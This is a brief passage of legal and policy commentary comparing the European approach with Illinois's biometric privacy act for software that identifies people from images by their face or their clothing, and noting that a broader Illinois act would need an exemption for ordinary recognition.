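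Software that brings up a person's name and biography affects that person in the same way whether it used their face or their clothes. The European approach seems better because it at least covers both, although it depends on a regulator that is willing and able to act. Illinois could extend its act to any method of linking a picture to a name, but it would then need an exemption for ordinary recognition. Otherwise, someone who recognised a neighbour in a news clip and wrote the name under it could owe the neighbour $1,000.
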